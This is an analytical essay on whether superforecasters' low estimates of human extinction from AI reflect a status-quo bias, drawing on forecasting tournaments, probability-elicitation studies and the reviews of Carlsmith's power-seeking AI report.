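An organiser could instead gather rare events of other kinds, such as coups in stable countries or failures of large banks. A set of 83 is feasible and would show whether someone can tell 3% from 0.38% in those fields. Applying the result to AI requires assuming that those events are similar enough to AI events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a spectrum of how reliably past cases guide estimates. Past tosses are a highly reliable guide to a coin. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Geopolitical estimates are less reliable, because analysts have to choose the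 reference class by intuition. Extinction by AI must be near the unreliable end.

Rare AI events that fall short of extinction would be more similar, but they might not be independent. If AI progress were much faster than expected, or safety measures much weaker, dozens of the events could happen together. 83 such questions might then provide about as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

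When the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the XPT's short-run questions, mechanical rules such as "no change" did well, partly because many of the questions concerned low-probability events that did not occur. Those results are a fair reason to respect the rules on questions of that kind, but they can't show whether each of those events had a 3% chance of happening or almost none.

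### What selection could and could not do

Two things follow for the selection argument, and they pull in different directions.

Superforecasters' records can't show that their estimate of AI risk is right. A forecaster who systematically assigns 0.38% to risks that are really 3% would have nearly the same Brier score as one who gets such risks right, so a good score is almost no evidence about which kind of forecaster a superforecaster is. This supports the weak version of the argument.

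But if scores barely depend on beliefs about tiny probabilities, tournaments can't have selected people for those beliefs either. On the recoded Good Judgment questions, superforecasters' Brier scores were better than trained teams' by 0.06. The penalty for saying 0.38% instead of 3% is 0.0007, about 1% of that gap. A forecaster's average score would worsen by that much only if every question in the tournament concerned a 3% risk, and IARPA tried to avoid such questions.

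Sempere's sorting mechanism is therefore weak in its direct form. People who dismiss rare events tend to score slightly better only when a tournament has too few questions about such events to affect anyone's rank much. If the questions are independent and each event has a true probability of 3%, a forecaster who says 0.38% is more likely than not to outscore one who says 3% on 22 or fewer questions, but the one who says 3% will probably score better on more.

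The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between XPT participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their beliefs about existential risk. If short-run contests directly rewarded dismissing catastrophes, the more accurate participants should have given lower risk estimates. The test isn't powerful, since many participants were already superforecasters and the differences in accuracy may have been partly luck. Still, we would expect this result if scores hardly depend on beliefs about tiny probabilities.

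If the tournaments caused a bias in the AI estimates, it would therefore have to be part of a more general habit that also affected ordinary questions. To lower an estimate from 3% to 0.38%, the habit would have to divide the odds by about eight. A forecaster who did that on every question would turn 20% into 3% and incur an expected penalty of 0.029 on each such question. Superforecasters clearly weren't doing this, because a month before the questions closed they gave change an average probability of about 21%, and it happened 20% of the time.

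A habit of subtracting a fixed number of percentage points would be much harder to detect. Someone who takes 2.6 points off every forecast turns 20% into 17.4%, which barely affects accuracy, but also turns 3% into 0.4%. On the 140 questions behind the Good Judgment comparison, luck alone could easily move the average gap between forecasts and outcomes by two or three points, so the data can't rule out a bias of that size. Nobody would apply the rule literally, because it gives a negative number for any risk below 2.6%, but plenty of people round small risks down to almost nothing.

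The strong version of the selection argument could still hold if superforecasters have a habit like that, or one that appears only when an event has no precedent. A large, uniform preference for the status quo would have ruined their scores on the questions that made them famous, so the argument can't depend on one.

### How the wording moves the number

All this treats 0.38% as a belief that people hold and then report. There is some doubt about whether it is that definite.

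The Forecasting Research Institute also put the extinction questions to several hundred members of the public, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Their median estimates for 2100 were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians.

The institute then asked the same people the question again, but this time it showed them eight or ten events with known probabilities and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The events included a coin toss, death by lightning (about 1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (about 1 in 10 million).

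| Outcome by 2100 | Public median, as a percentage | Public median, as "1 in X" with examples | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The arguments about AI had not changed between the two surveys. Changing the question shifted the estimates by a factor of 600,000, far more than the factor of eight between superforecasters and AI experts.

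It is unclear which of the two changes had the larger effect. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT argued that the wording was enough, because people see odds in lotteries, where the chances are minute, and percentages in elections, where they mostly run from 5% to 95%. Another expected the very unlikely examples to matter more, and suggested separating the two explanations by giving some people the same examples written as percentages, and others the "1 in X" form with examples of more likely events, such as a fair die landing on five.

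The institute's follow-up gives some support to the second one. When the institute removed the least likely examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. They may have been badly calibrated, as Karger notes, or using the bottom of the list to say that the risk was very small. In the second case, "1 in 30 million" is closer to a word like "negligible" than to a measurement.

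People can also see a very high number as optimistic. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked on a podcast how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She wanted to be an optimist and said something like 15%.

Karger takes the survey as a sign that precise comparisons would lead people to give lower forecasts of risk, but lower forecasts are not necessarily more accurate. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that the "1 in X" format can itself mislead, because readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 when they see the bigger number. It suggests giving a statistic in more than one format, and using frequencies such as "5 in every 1,000 people" for risks below 1%. Such frequencies are awkward for extinction because they count the people affected, and extinction would kill everyone if it happened.

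### Would superforecasters and experts move as much?

In the same interview, published in September 2024, Karger said the institute had not yet tried the second format on superforecasters or experts but might. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most experts had thought about the risks before anyone asked them for a number and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

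Both reasons seem sound, but even a much smaller effect could matter. The new format lowered the public's answer by far more than a factor of 1,000. If it lowered the other two groups' answers by just 1,000, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the AI experts' 3% would become about 1 in 33,000. A policymaker might reasonably treat either as a different kind of problem from a 3% risk.

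The format alone can't explain the gap between the two groups, because both answered the same questions in the same way. It could contribute if the experts were more reluctant than the superforecasters to write numbers below 1%. But both groups put the risk of extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes at 0.004%, so the experts as a group could give very small numbers when they thought the evidence supported them.

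The survey puts the direction of any correction in doubt. The selection argument implies that 0.38% is too low. But psychologists have found since Kahneman and Tversky's work in 1979 that people tend to ignore very small probabilities in ordinary life and to overweight them once someone draws attention to them. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, which sets out the Forecasting Research Institute's plans after the tournament, calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the physical principle that measuring a thing can disturb it. The XPT asked people to think about extinction for four months. If this effect applies to them, their estimates are too high, and a bias towards the status quo could be cancelling part of that error. Nobody knows the size of either effect in superforecasters.

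### Research on eliciting small probabilities

After the XPT, the institute named better methods for low-probability forecasts as one of its next aims. Pavel Atanasov, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, has since led a large experiment that gets around the lack of outcomes by using risks with known rates. Researchers can ask how likely a person is to die from lightning or a falling fridge, vary how they ask, and see which version produces the most accurate answers. Karger reported in 2024 that some methods produced more accurate answers than others. The team had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people by then, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold.

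*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of asking people to forecast a continuous quantity. A probability question gives a value and asks how likely the quantity is to exceed it. A quantile question gives a probability and asks for the matching value, such as the level that the quantity has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The 1,147 participants took a series of surveys and answered two of the sets of questions in both forms.

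Karger and colleagues also suggested letting people practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, and breaking an unlikely outcome into a chain of more likely steps. If extinction requires three events in a row, each with a 15% chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.15³, or about 0.34%, and the forecaster only has to judge probabilities of a familiar size. The method can also hide errors, because they multiply across the steps. Raising each step from 15% to 31%, slightly more than doubling it, makes the final answer nearly nine times larger, at about 3%.

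Researchers know the right answers to questions about lightning deaths and simulated worlds, so they can use these questions to test which way of asking distorts people's beliefs least. But even superforecasters who answer in the best format still have to form a belief about AI, and practice with lightning questions won't give them a basis for one.

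## Whether short-range skill carries over to distant and unprecedented events

Step 4 of the selection argument is that superforecasters' habit of expecting little change carries over to events where it is a poor guide. Extinction by AI before 2100 could be such an event because it may be decades away and nothing like it has happened before. Forecasts on other subjects provide some evidence about both long horizons and unprecedented events. The evidence on long horizons is better, but hardly any of it comes from superforecasters.

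### Accuracy over longer horizons

Before the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock spent years collecting predictions from political specialists, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. In a 2015 passage quoted by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance" over five years, a weaker claim than the one people sometimes cite the book for, that forecasts five years out are no better than chance. He added that there is no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from lucky hits and "the excruciatingly obvious". If he is right, no forecaster has a track record to support a prediction about 2100.

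The decline was smaller than the phrase suggests. Muehlhauser (2019) re-examined the scores in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* The specialists' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies grew from about 15 percentage points to 16. The specialists were therefore not far from chance even after one year.

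Superforecasters started out much more accurate than regular forecasters, so their accuracy had more room to decline. An unpublished Good Judgment Project report to IARPA, which Open Philanthropy describes, tracks forecasters' accuracy over a little more than a year, using a measure of discrimination on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before questions closed, regular forecasters were roughly at chance. Superforecasters did substantially better, and they were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

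Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with a slow decline over longer periods. Only questions that stayed open for more than a year could count towards the 375-day figure, and they may have been easier, which could also explain the result.

Muehlhauser looked for older collections of long-range forecasts and commissioned a new study of several hundred forecasts, but found it hard to learn anything from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few came with probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare them with, so skilled forecasters were hard to distinguish from people who had picked easy questions.

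The commissioned study also handled no-change forecasts badly. It treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast listed the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the study scored the forecast as off by 13 years. It gave many other no-change forecasts a timing error of zero. Because this scoring was so inconsistent, the study can't show whether expecting little change was a good strategy.

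### Forecasts that took 25 years to settle

A better test became possible in 2022, when some forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 came due. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers of 13 participants from 1988 and 34 from 1997. The participants had given probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

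In both years Tetlock asked whether each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm this with a test explosion. In 1997 he also asked 40 questions about whether particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Fifteen participants counted as specialists on nuclear weapons and nine as specialists on borders.

The researchers picked these slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, change occurred on 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions. Participants answered in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round down to zero if they thought the probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero.

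Because so many questions resolved as no change, good scores might show only that the participants had predicted no change. The table compares their Brier scores with those of two mechanical forecasts. One is always a 0% chance of change, and the other is always the share of questions on which change occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Always 0% | Always the true share | Non-specialists | Specialists |
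|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over five years, the no-change forecast did as well on nuclear weapons as the specialists and slightly better than the non-specialists. Over 25 years, both groups easily beat it. The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers within that time and 9% to those that didn't. On borders, the specialists' corresponding averages were 37% and 14%, and they were no more accurate than the non-specialists. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up note, finds the same difference between nuclear weapons and borders.

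The zeros helped to keep the scores low, then, but they don't explain why people beat the no-change forecast.

However, some of the success was fairly easy. The five nuclear changes involved only India, Pakistan and North Korea, and the last two were counted in both years. India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history, although the specialists kept their lead when the researchers treated only the actual cases of proliferation as hard.

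The participants also did not consistently expect too little change. In their 25-year forecasts, they overestimated the probability of change by about six percentage points for nuclear weapons and underestimated it by about three points for borders, where their average forecast was about 20% and change happened 23% of the time.

The critics get more support from how people extended their forecasts from five years to 25. If an event has a 10% chance in the next five years, and the risk stays the same, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who began at 10% or higher raised their longer-range forecasts by less than this formula requires. Someone who did the same with a five-year forecast of AI risk could reach a figure for 2100 that was far too low, even if the five-year forecast was right. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula, much as superforecasters had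 come closer than regular forecasters on the Syria question.

The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next ten years, the nuclear specialists gave an average of 5%, well below the others' 13%, but for the next hundred years the averages were nearly the same, at 40% and 42%. A constant risk of 5% per decade comes to 40% over a century, which matches the specialists' answer, while 13% per decade comes to 75%, far above the others' answer. This is only a rough check, because averages across people don't compound precisely.

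No nuclear war occurred in the first 25 years, so the specialists have scored better so far. If one had broken out by 2007, their Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

This study is good evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which Tetlock had doubted in 2015. It is much weaker evidence about step 4, because no tournament had selected these participants for accuracy on short-range questions. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that top forecasters may be adapted to ordinary outcomes and more likely to be blindsided by extreme ones, and that there may be a trade-off between accuracy in short tournaments and in long ones. This is very close to the critics' view, and the study does not resolve it.

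The same question arises for AI forecasting systems. If a developer tunes a language model on questions that settle within months, a good score shows only that the model is good at questions of that kind. A developer could also run a long-range test that isn't possible with people, by training a model only on text written before 2000 and asking it about the next 25 years. Keeping later text out would be difficult, and a single history book in the training data could give away the answers.

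### COVID-19 and the invasion of Ukraine

Critics' favourite example of the status quo failing to hold comes from early 2020. On 20 February, a group of superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the World Health Organization would report more than 200,000 cases of COVID-19 a month later, which it did. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *It's the ignorance, stupid* adds that two weeks after the forecast, the group had seen no reason to revise it.

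Law (2020), in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, describes as a success what seems to be the same episode. In early February, Good Judgment's team predicted between 100,000 and 200,000 cases by 20 March, and the count reached 200,000 on 19 March. If it had reached that number a couple of days later, the 3% forecast would have looked excellent.

The superforecasters' estimate was nearly right, but they were far too confident in it. They did expect the count to rise, since it was still below 100,000 when they gave the 3%. But they gave almost no chance to faster growth, and an epidemic growing exponentially can easily exceed a range whose top is only twice its bottom.

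Many others were also too slow. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) notes that the US stock market reached a record high on 12 February. In an early survey of 18 experts, the average estimate was 20,000 US cases by a date when the actual count was 122,653, and only three experts gave an 80% range that included the actual count. Because experts and investors made the same mistake, it is weak evidence of a fault peculiar to people who win forecasting tournaments.

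Tetlock told Law that the experts had been very good at warning about the fundamental danger, and that talented amateurs seemed better at putting probabilities on what would happen next. He may well be right, but this doesn't support using superforecasters to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, which is a question about a fundamental danger.

Later in the pandemic, disruption had become the status quo. Good Judgment's review of its own work, *COVID-19* (2022), calls its superforecasters exceptionally accurate on nine questions about the reopening of sport, travel, entertainment and education. Nine questions are very few, and a habit of expecting little change could have helped if reopening was slow.

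The same habit would have led to a wrong forecast on vaccines. In June 2020 the US official Anthony Fauci hoped for a vaccine by the end of the year. The superforecaster Steve Roth thought that unrealistic and considered mid-2021 more likely. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020. Roth was only one forecaster, but the critics predict this kind of error.

Forecasters did better on Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, although the figures come from websites open to anyone and don't show what superforecasters thought. According to Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict*, the site's users gave an invasion a 35% chance on 12 December, 52% on 18 January and 75% on 19 February. The final crowd forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site was 89%. The probability on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, rose much more slowly, to 36% on 14 February and barely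 50% just before the invasion, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting*.

The Metaculus crowd seems to have done at least as well as the experts. In a survey before the invasion, 36 of 60 regional specialists expected Russia to use military force against Ukraine within a year. The survey question was also easier to answer "yes" to, because it covered operations much smaller than the invasion.

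Once the war had begun, forecasters overestimated change instead. At the end of February, they gave a 69% chance that Kyiv would fall by April, then lowered it to 14% over the next two weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022). People who always expected little change would hardly have given such a high probability to a capital city falling within weeks. They may have expected events to continue in the direction they were already going.

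None of these cases should carry much weight. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 3% to each of 100 independent events, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them happens. Critics will remember that one and overlook the 97 or so that didn't happen, and admirers can select cases too. To avoid this selection, researchers can fix a set of questions in advance and count how many of the events given 3% occur.

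A single surprise is also weak evidence that a moderate forecast was wrong. Slate Star Codex mentions that superforecasters gave Brexit a 23% chance shortly before the vote, but events with a 23% chance should happen nearly a quarter of the time.

The COVID-19 and Ukraine questions were also mostly about events a few weeks or months away. They test how forecasters handle an unfamiliar event once there are signs that it is coming. How quickly someone notices such signs doesn't necessarily show whether their estimate for the next eighty years is sensible.

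### Tetlock and Taleb on extreme events

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, objects more generally that skill at yes-or-no questions provides almost no information about extreme events. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) argued that most real-world risks vary in size and that yes-or-no bets capture them poorly. Tetlock has since said that they recognised the two approaches as complementary, while Taleb says they argued the opposite.

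The dispute became public after Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, called superforecasting a "masquerade". They were writing about fat-tailed quantities, such as pandemic deaths, where a few enormous cases account for most of the total. In one such distribution they plot, 85% of observations fall below the average, and half fall below 13% of it. A forecaster who estimates the average from a typical past case will therefore guess much too low.

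Taleb and his co-authors later set out the difference between probability and harm in a formula. In Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, *P*(*x*) is the probability that the harm exceeds *x*. The expected harm from events above a threshold *K* is then

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity.

Tournament forecasters estimate only *P*(*K*), which determines the first term. The second term depends on how quickly *P*(*x*) falls as the harm *x* grows. If *P*(*x*) is proportional to *x*<sup>−α</sup> with α above 1, the second term equals the first divided by α − 1.

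Suppose there is a 1% chance of a war that kills more than 10 million people. The first term is 100,000 expected deaths. The second term adds 50,000 if α = 3 and a million if α = 1.1. Taleb and colleagues put α below 1 for both pandemics and wars, which would make the second term infinite if the size of the world's population didn't limit it. A forecaster could therefore get the 1% exactly right and still not know how much harm to expect.

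This argument is strong for wars and pandemics but applies much less to human extinction. Extinction kills everyone, so its size doesn't vary, and whether it happens is a yes-or-no question. The formula matters more for the XPT's catastrophe question, where a "yes" could mean the death of 10% of humanity or nearly all of it.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied to the 2020 paper in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), saying that superforecasting was not designed to assess extreme risks. They compare Taleb to someone who dismisses a 30% improvement in eyesight because people still can't spot predators miles away.

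They also argue that Taleb can't avoid estimating probabilities. Taleb and colleagues want precaution against systemic risks but accept that some risk claims are frivolous, and telling serious claims from frivolous ones requires judging how likely each threat is. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any new technology. That seems right, though it shows only that people need such estimates, not that superforecasters are good at making them.

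An illustration in the same reply shows how little their skill might help. It uses rough figures for how well superforecasters and regular forecasters tell real threats from false alarms:

| Share of real threats caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The false-alarm figures are the share of harmless cases that would set off a warning. For a policymaker willing to miss half of all threats, superforecasters roughly halve the false alarms. But people who worry about extinction want to catch nearly every threat, and when 99% must be caught, the two groups' false-alarm rates differ little. These figures also assume ordinary tournament questions. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and write that nobody has tested whether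 superforecaster teams can adapt to extreme risks.

That concession matters more to the selection argument than anything in Taleb's mathematics. It amounts to accepting much of the weak version, but it doesn't support the strong one, because forecasters whose skill fades could err in either direction. Fat tails do suggest a direction, since typical past cases understate the average harm, but anyone who reasons from past cases risks underestimating the harm, whether or not they have entered a tournament.

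Each side also chose an example that suits its argument. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 if early warnings had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask whether moving the estimated risk of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. The gap between 0.38% and 3% for AI extinction is much closer to the pandemic example, but IARPA drew its questions from the range that includes the South China Sea example.

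## The reasons superforecasters give for low AI risk

Step 5 of the selection argument fails if the reasons superforecasters gave are enough to support their low estimates. The XPT teams recorded their reasons, and superforecasters have since defended similar estimates in reviews of a well-known report on AI risk and in a two-month debate with people who think the risk is high.

### What the XPT teams wrote

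Each XPT team summarised the arguments its members had made. By the later stages, superforecasters and experts were on the same teams, so some of the arguments for a low estimate may have come from experts. Most of those arguments fall into five kinds.

| Reason for a low estimate | What it rests on | Usual reply |
|---|---|---|
| No technology has wiped out humanity before | Base rate | No past technology is a close match |
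| Earlier predictions about AI were hype | Base rate | AI has advanced quickly for a decade |
| General AI needs breakthroughs that may not come soon | Causal claim | Larger models keep gaining abilities nobody programmed |
| Killing everyone is extremely hard | Causal claim | Advanced AI could invent new means |
| People would resist, regulate or keep control | Causal claim | Speed and profit push people to hand over control |

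The first reason comes closest to a pure outside view. One team thought extinction very unlikely on even "the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". But a record of no extinctions isn't enough to produce the superforecasters' 0.38%. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of harm in the next case after *n* harmless ones, gives 1/(*n* + 2). Ten harmless technologies would give about 8%, and thirty would give the AI experts' 3%. To get 0.38%, a forecaster has to count about 260 past technologies as comparable to an AI that outperforms people. The rule is crude, and nobody would be left to record an extinction, but the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on which technologies are counted as comparable.

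The argument from hype relies on the base rate of failed predictions about AI. Team members pointed out that AI had missed its forecast dates and that enthusiasts such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made bold claims that didn't come true. This is a fair reason to expect advanced AI later than its promoters do, but not to expect it to be safe once it arrives.

The third reason is that deep learning, the method behind current systems, might have limits that more data and computing power could not overcome, as some experts held. General AI would then have to wait for a scientific breakthrough, and nobody can predict when one will come. This was a respectable view in 2022, although superforecasters went on to underestimate AI progress.

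Teams gave the most detail on how hard it would be to kill everyone. The XPT defined extinction as a population below 5,000. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes, who need nothing from the rest of the world, number about ten thousand. Another argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons, since neither could threaten it. Others answered that an AI could kill people without hunting them, for example as a side effect of lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

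This is a good argument for thinking extinction less likely than catastrophe, but it explains little of the disagreement in the XPT. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the AI experts' was 25% of theirs, so both groups made a similar allowance for survivors. They still differed almost sixfold on catastrophe, which doesn't require killing everyone.

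The fifth reason is that people might protect themselves. Teams mentioned laws, built-in fail-safes, AI systems that check one another, and the armed forces of several nuclear powers, which would presumably fight back. One team added that forecasters tend to underrate defence when they have no base rate for it. Superforecasters' experience may be useful here, because whether governments respond in time to a visible threat is partly a geopolitical question.

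One reply was that militaries want faster decisions, so they may give AI a role in nuclear command. One team cited a 2022 forecasting contest in which people underpredicted AI progress on most benchmarks but overpredicted it on the one related to safety.

Three of the five reasons are therefore causal claims that anyone can dispute on their merits. A forecaster who assumed that nothing would happen wouldn't need them, but one who started from a feeling that extinction is absurd could find such reasons afterwards. Asking how the estimates change when an assumption changes is a better test of status quo bias.

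### Assuming that advanced AI arrives

After the XPT, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or something equally transformative. In a separate question, it asked them to assume explosive growth by 2070, meaning a year in which world output rose more than 15% above its previous peak. The table shows the median estimates of extinction risk from the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts who answered.

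| Assumption and date | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AGI by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 7% |
| Explosive growth by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| Explosive growth by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 5% |

The figures in the first row are lower than the XPT's headline figures because only some participants answered the survey. The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled, to 1%, when they assumed that AGI would arrive. Their original estimate was therefore low partly because they expected AGI to take a long time, as it would be if their stated reasons were sincere.

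Doubts that AGI will arrive don't explain most of the gap between superforecasters and experts. The experts' estimate of extinction risk was about nine times the superforecasters' without an assumption of AGI, and still six times as high when FRI told forecasters to assume it. Even then, superforecasters gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving to the end of the century. The gap fell to threefold when forecasters assumed explosive growth, mainly because the experts' estimate was lower than it was under AGI.

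The rise to 1% may also be partly due to the question's wording. In the tournament, participants estimated the probability of extinction caused by AI. In the follow-up, they were asked to assume AGI and estimate the probability of "human extinction", with no cause named. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause had already been 1% in the tournament. Some may have included nuclear war and pandemics in their follow-up answer, in which case assuming AGI changed their estimates by less than the table suggests.

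The superforecasters thought the assumption itself was unlikely. They gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance and explosive growth by 2070 only 3.75%. The second figure fits poorly with some of their other forecasts. In the XPT, they had predicted the price of computing power, spending on the largest AI training runs and the efficiency of algorithms. A model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra uses these inputs to estimate when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train an AI that transforms the economy. With the superforecasters' predictions and Cotra's assumptions about how much computing power is needed, the model gives about a 35% chance of such an AI by 2070.

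Superforecasters can reject Cotra's model without contradicting themselves, since enough computing power might not produce transformative AI, and transformative AI might not produce 15% growth. Still, there is a ninefold difference between what their forecasts of the individual trends imply and their forecast of the overall outcome. We would expect this if they predicted each trend sensibly but then resisted the conclusion, so it is some of the better evidence that they habitually favor the status quo.

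### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, broke the risk from power-seeking AI into six premises and multiplied their probabilities. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament project, asked superforecasters to do the same. Twenty-one answered in September 2022, and 17 let the company publish their reviews. More superforecasters later joined them on a shared platform, where they challenged one another and gave final forecasts in May 2023.

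| Premise, by 2070, assuming the ones before it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
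| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave a 42% chance that the first three premises are all true, meaning that developers will have the means and the motive to build such systems and will find safe ones much harder to build. This is twice Carlsmith's 21%, and people who refuse to expect change would not have answered this way. The superforecasters' lower overall estimate comes entirely from the last three premises, whose combined probability is about 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

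The fourth and fifth premises concern whether people will catch the problem before it gets out of hand, as does the XPT teams' argument about countermeasures. The sixth is mostly about values. Carlsmith treats it as closer to ethics than to forecasting, and sees little reason to defer to superforecasters on it. If the superforecasters had given it 95%, as Carlsmith did, the product of their probabilities would have been 0.5%.

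Multiplying six probabilities can also give too low a result, because people may forget to assume that the earlier premises are true or hesitate to give any premise a probability near 100%. When the superforecasters estimated the overall probability directly, they said 1%, five times the product of their six estimates. They gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, compared with 13% in the XPT survey. The two surveys had different respondents and definitions, but the newer survey's final forecasts also came after OpenAI released GPT-4, when few people still thought that AI had stalled.

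In the first round, the estimates ranged from nearly zero to 15%, with a median of 0.3%. Good Judgment listed ten of the reviewers as AI experts, and their median was about 0.15%, no higher than the others'. Ignorance of AI is therefore not enough to explain superforecasters' low estimates, though only ten people were in the expert group and "expert" is a broad label.

Carlsmith changed his view only somewhat after reading the reviews, because he did not find the written arguments persuasive. But he also thought that skilled forecasters' biggest advantage might be in how they weigh considerations, which is hard to put into an argument. This is a fair defence of the forecasts, but it also makes them very hard to check, because a habit of favouring the status quo would be just as invisible in the written reasons.

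### Participants' accounts

Some people who worked with superforecasters thought they hadn't considered the arguments at all, though this evidence is anecdotal. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT, wrote that many of the others suspected recent AI progress was the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He found this understandable, because anyone who followed AI through the news would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with success always about thirty years away, and industries rarely switch from overstating their progress to understating it. But he couldn't get the doubters to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

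McCluskey's main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the problem began to look solvable. But the organisers gave participants 59 questions to discuss, which McCluskey thought spread the debate too thinly to deal with many such obstacles.

A former Metaculus employee who had often asked superforecasters and other professional forecasters about AI reported that they were almost entirely unaware of the arguments for extreme risk and had no interest in engaging with them. The employee argued that this wasn't disagreement, because disagreeing with an argument requires understanding it.

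Both accounts come from people who already took AI more seriously than the forecasters they describe. Another XPT participant complained instead that most of the worried camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning. Others complained that people on all sides put in too little effort. One recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is contradictory. The accounts make it plausible that some low estimates were careless, but they don't show how many were, or whether more care would have raised them.

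### The adversarial collaboration

FRI tested that last possibility in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what they disagree about and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom FRI expected to put it above 10%.

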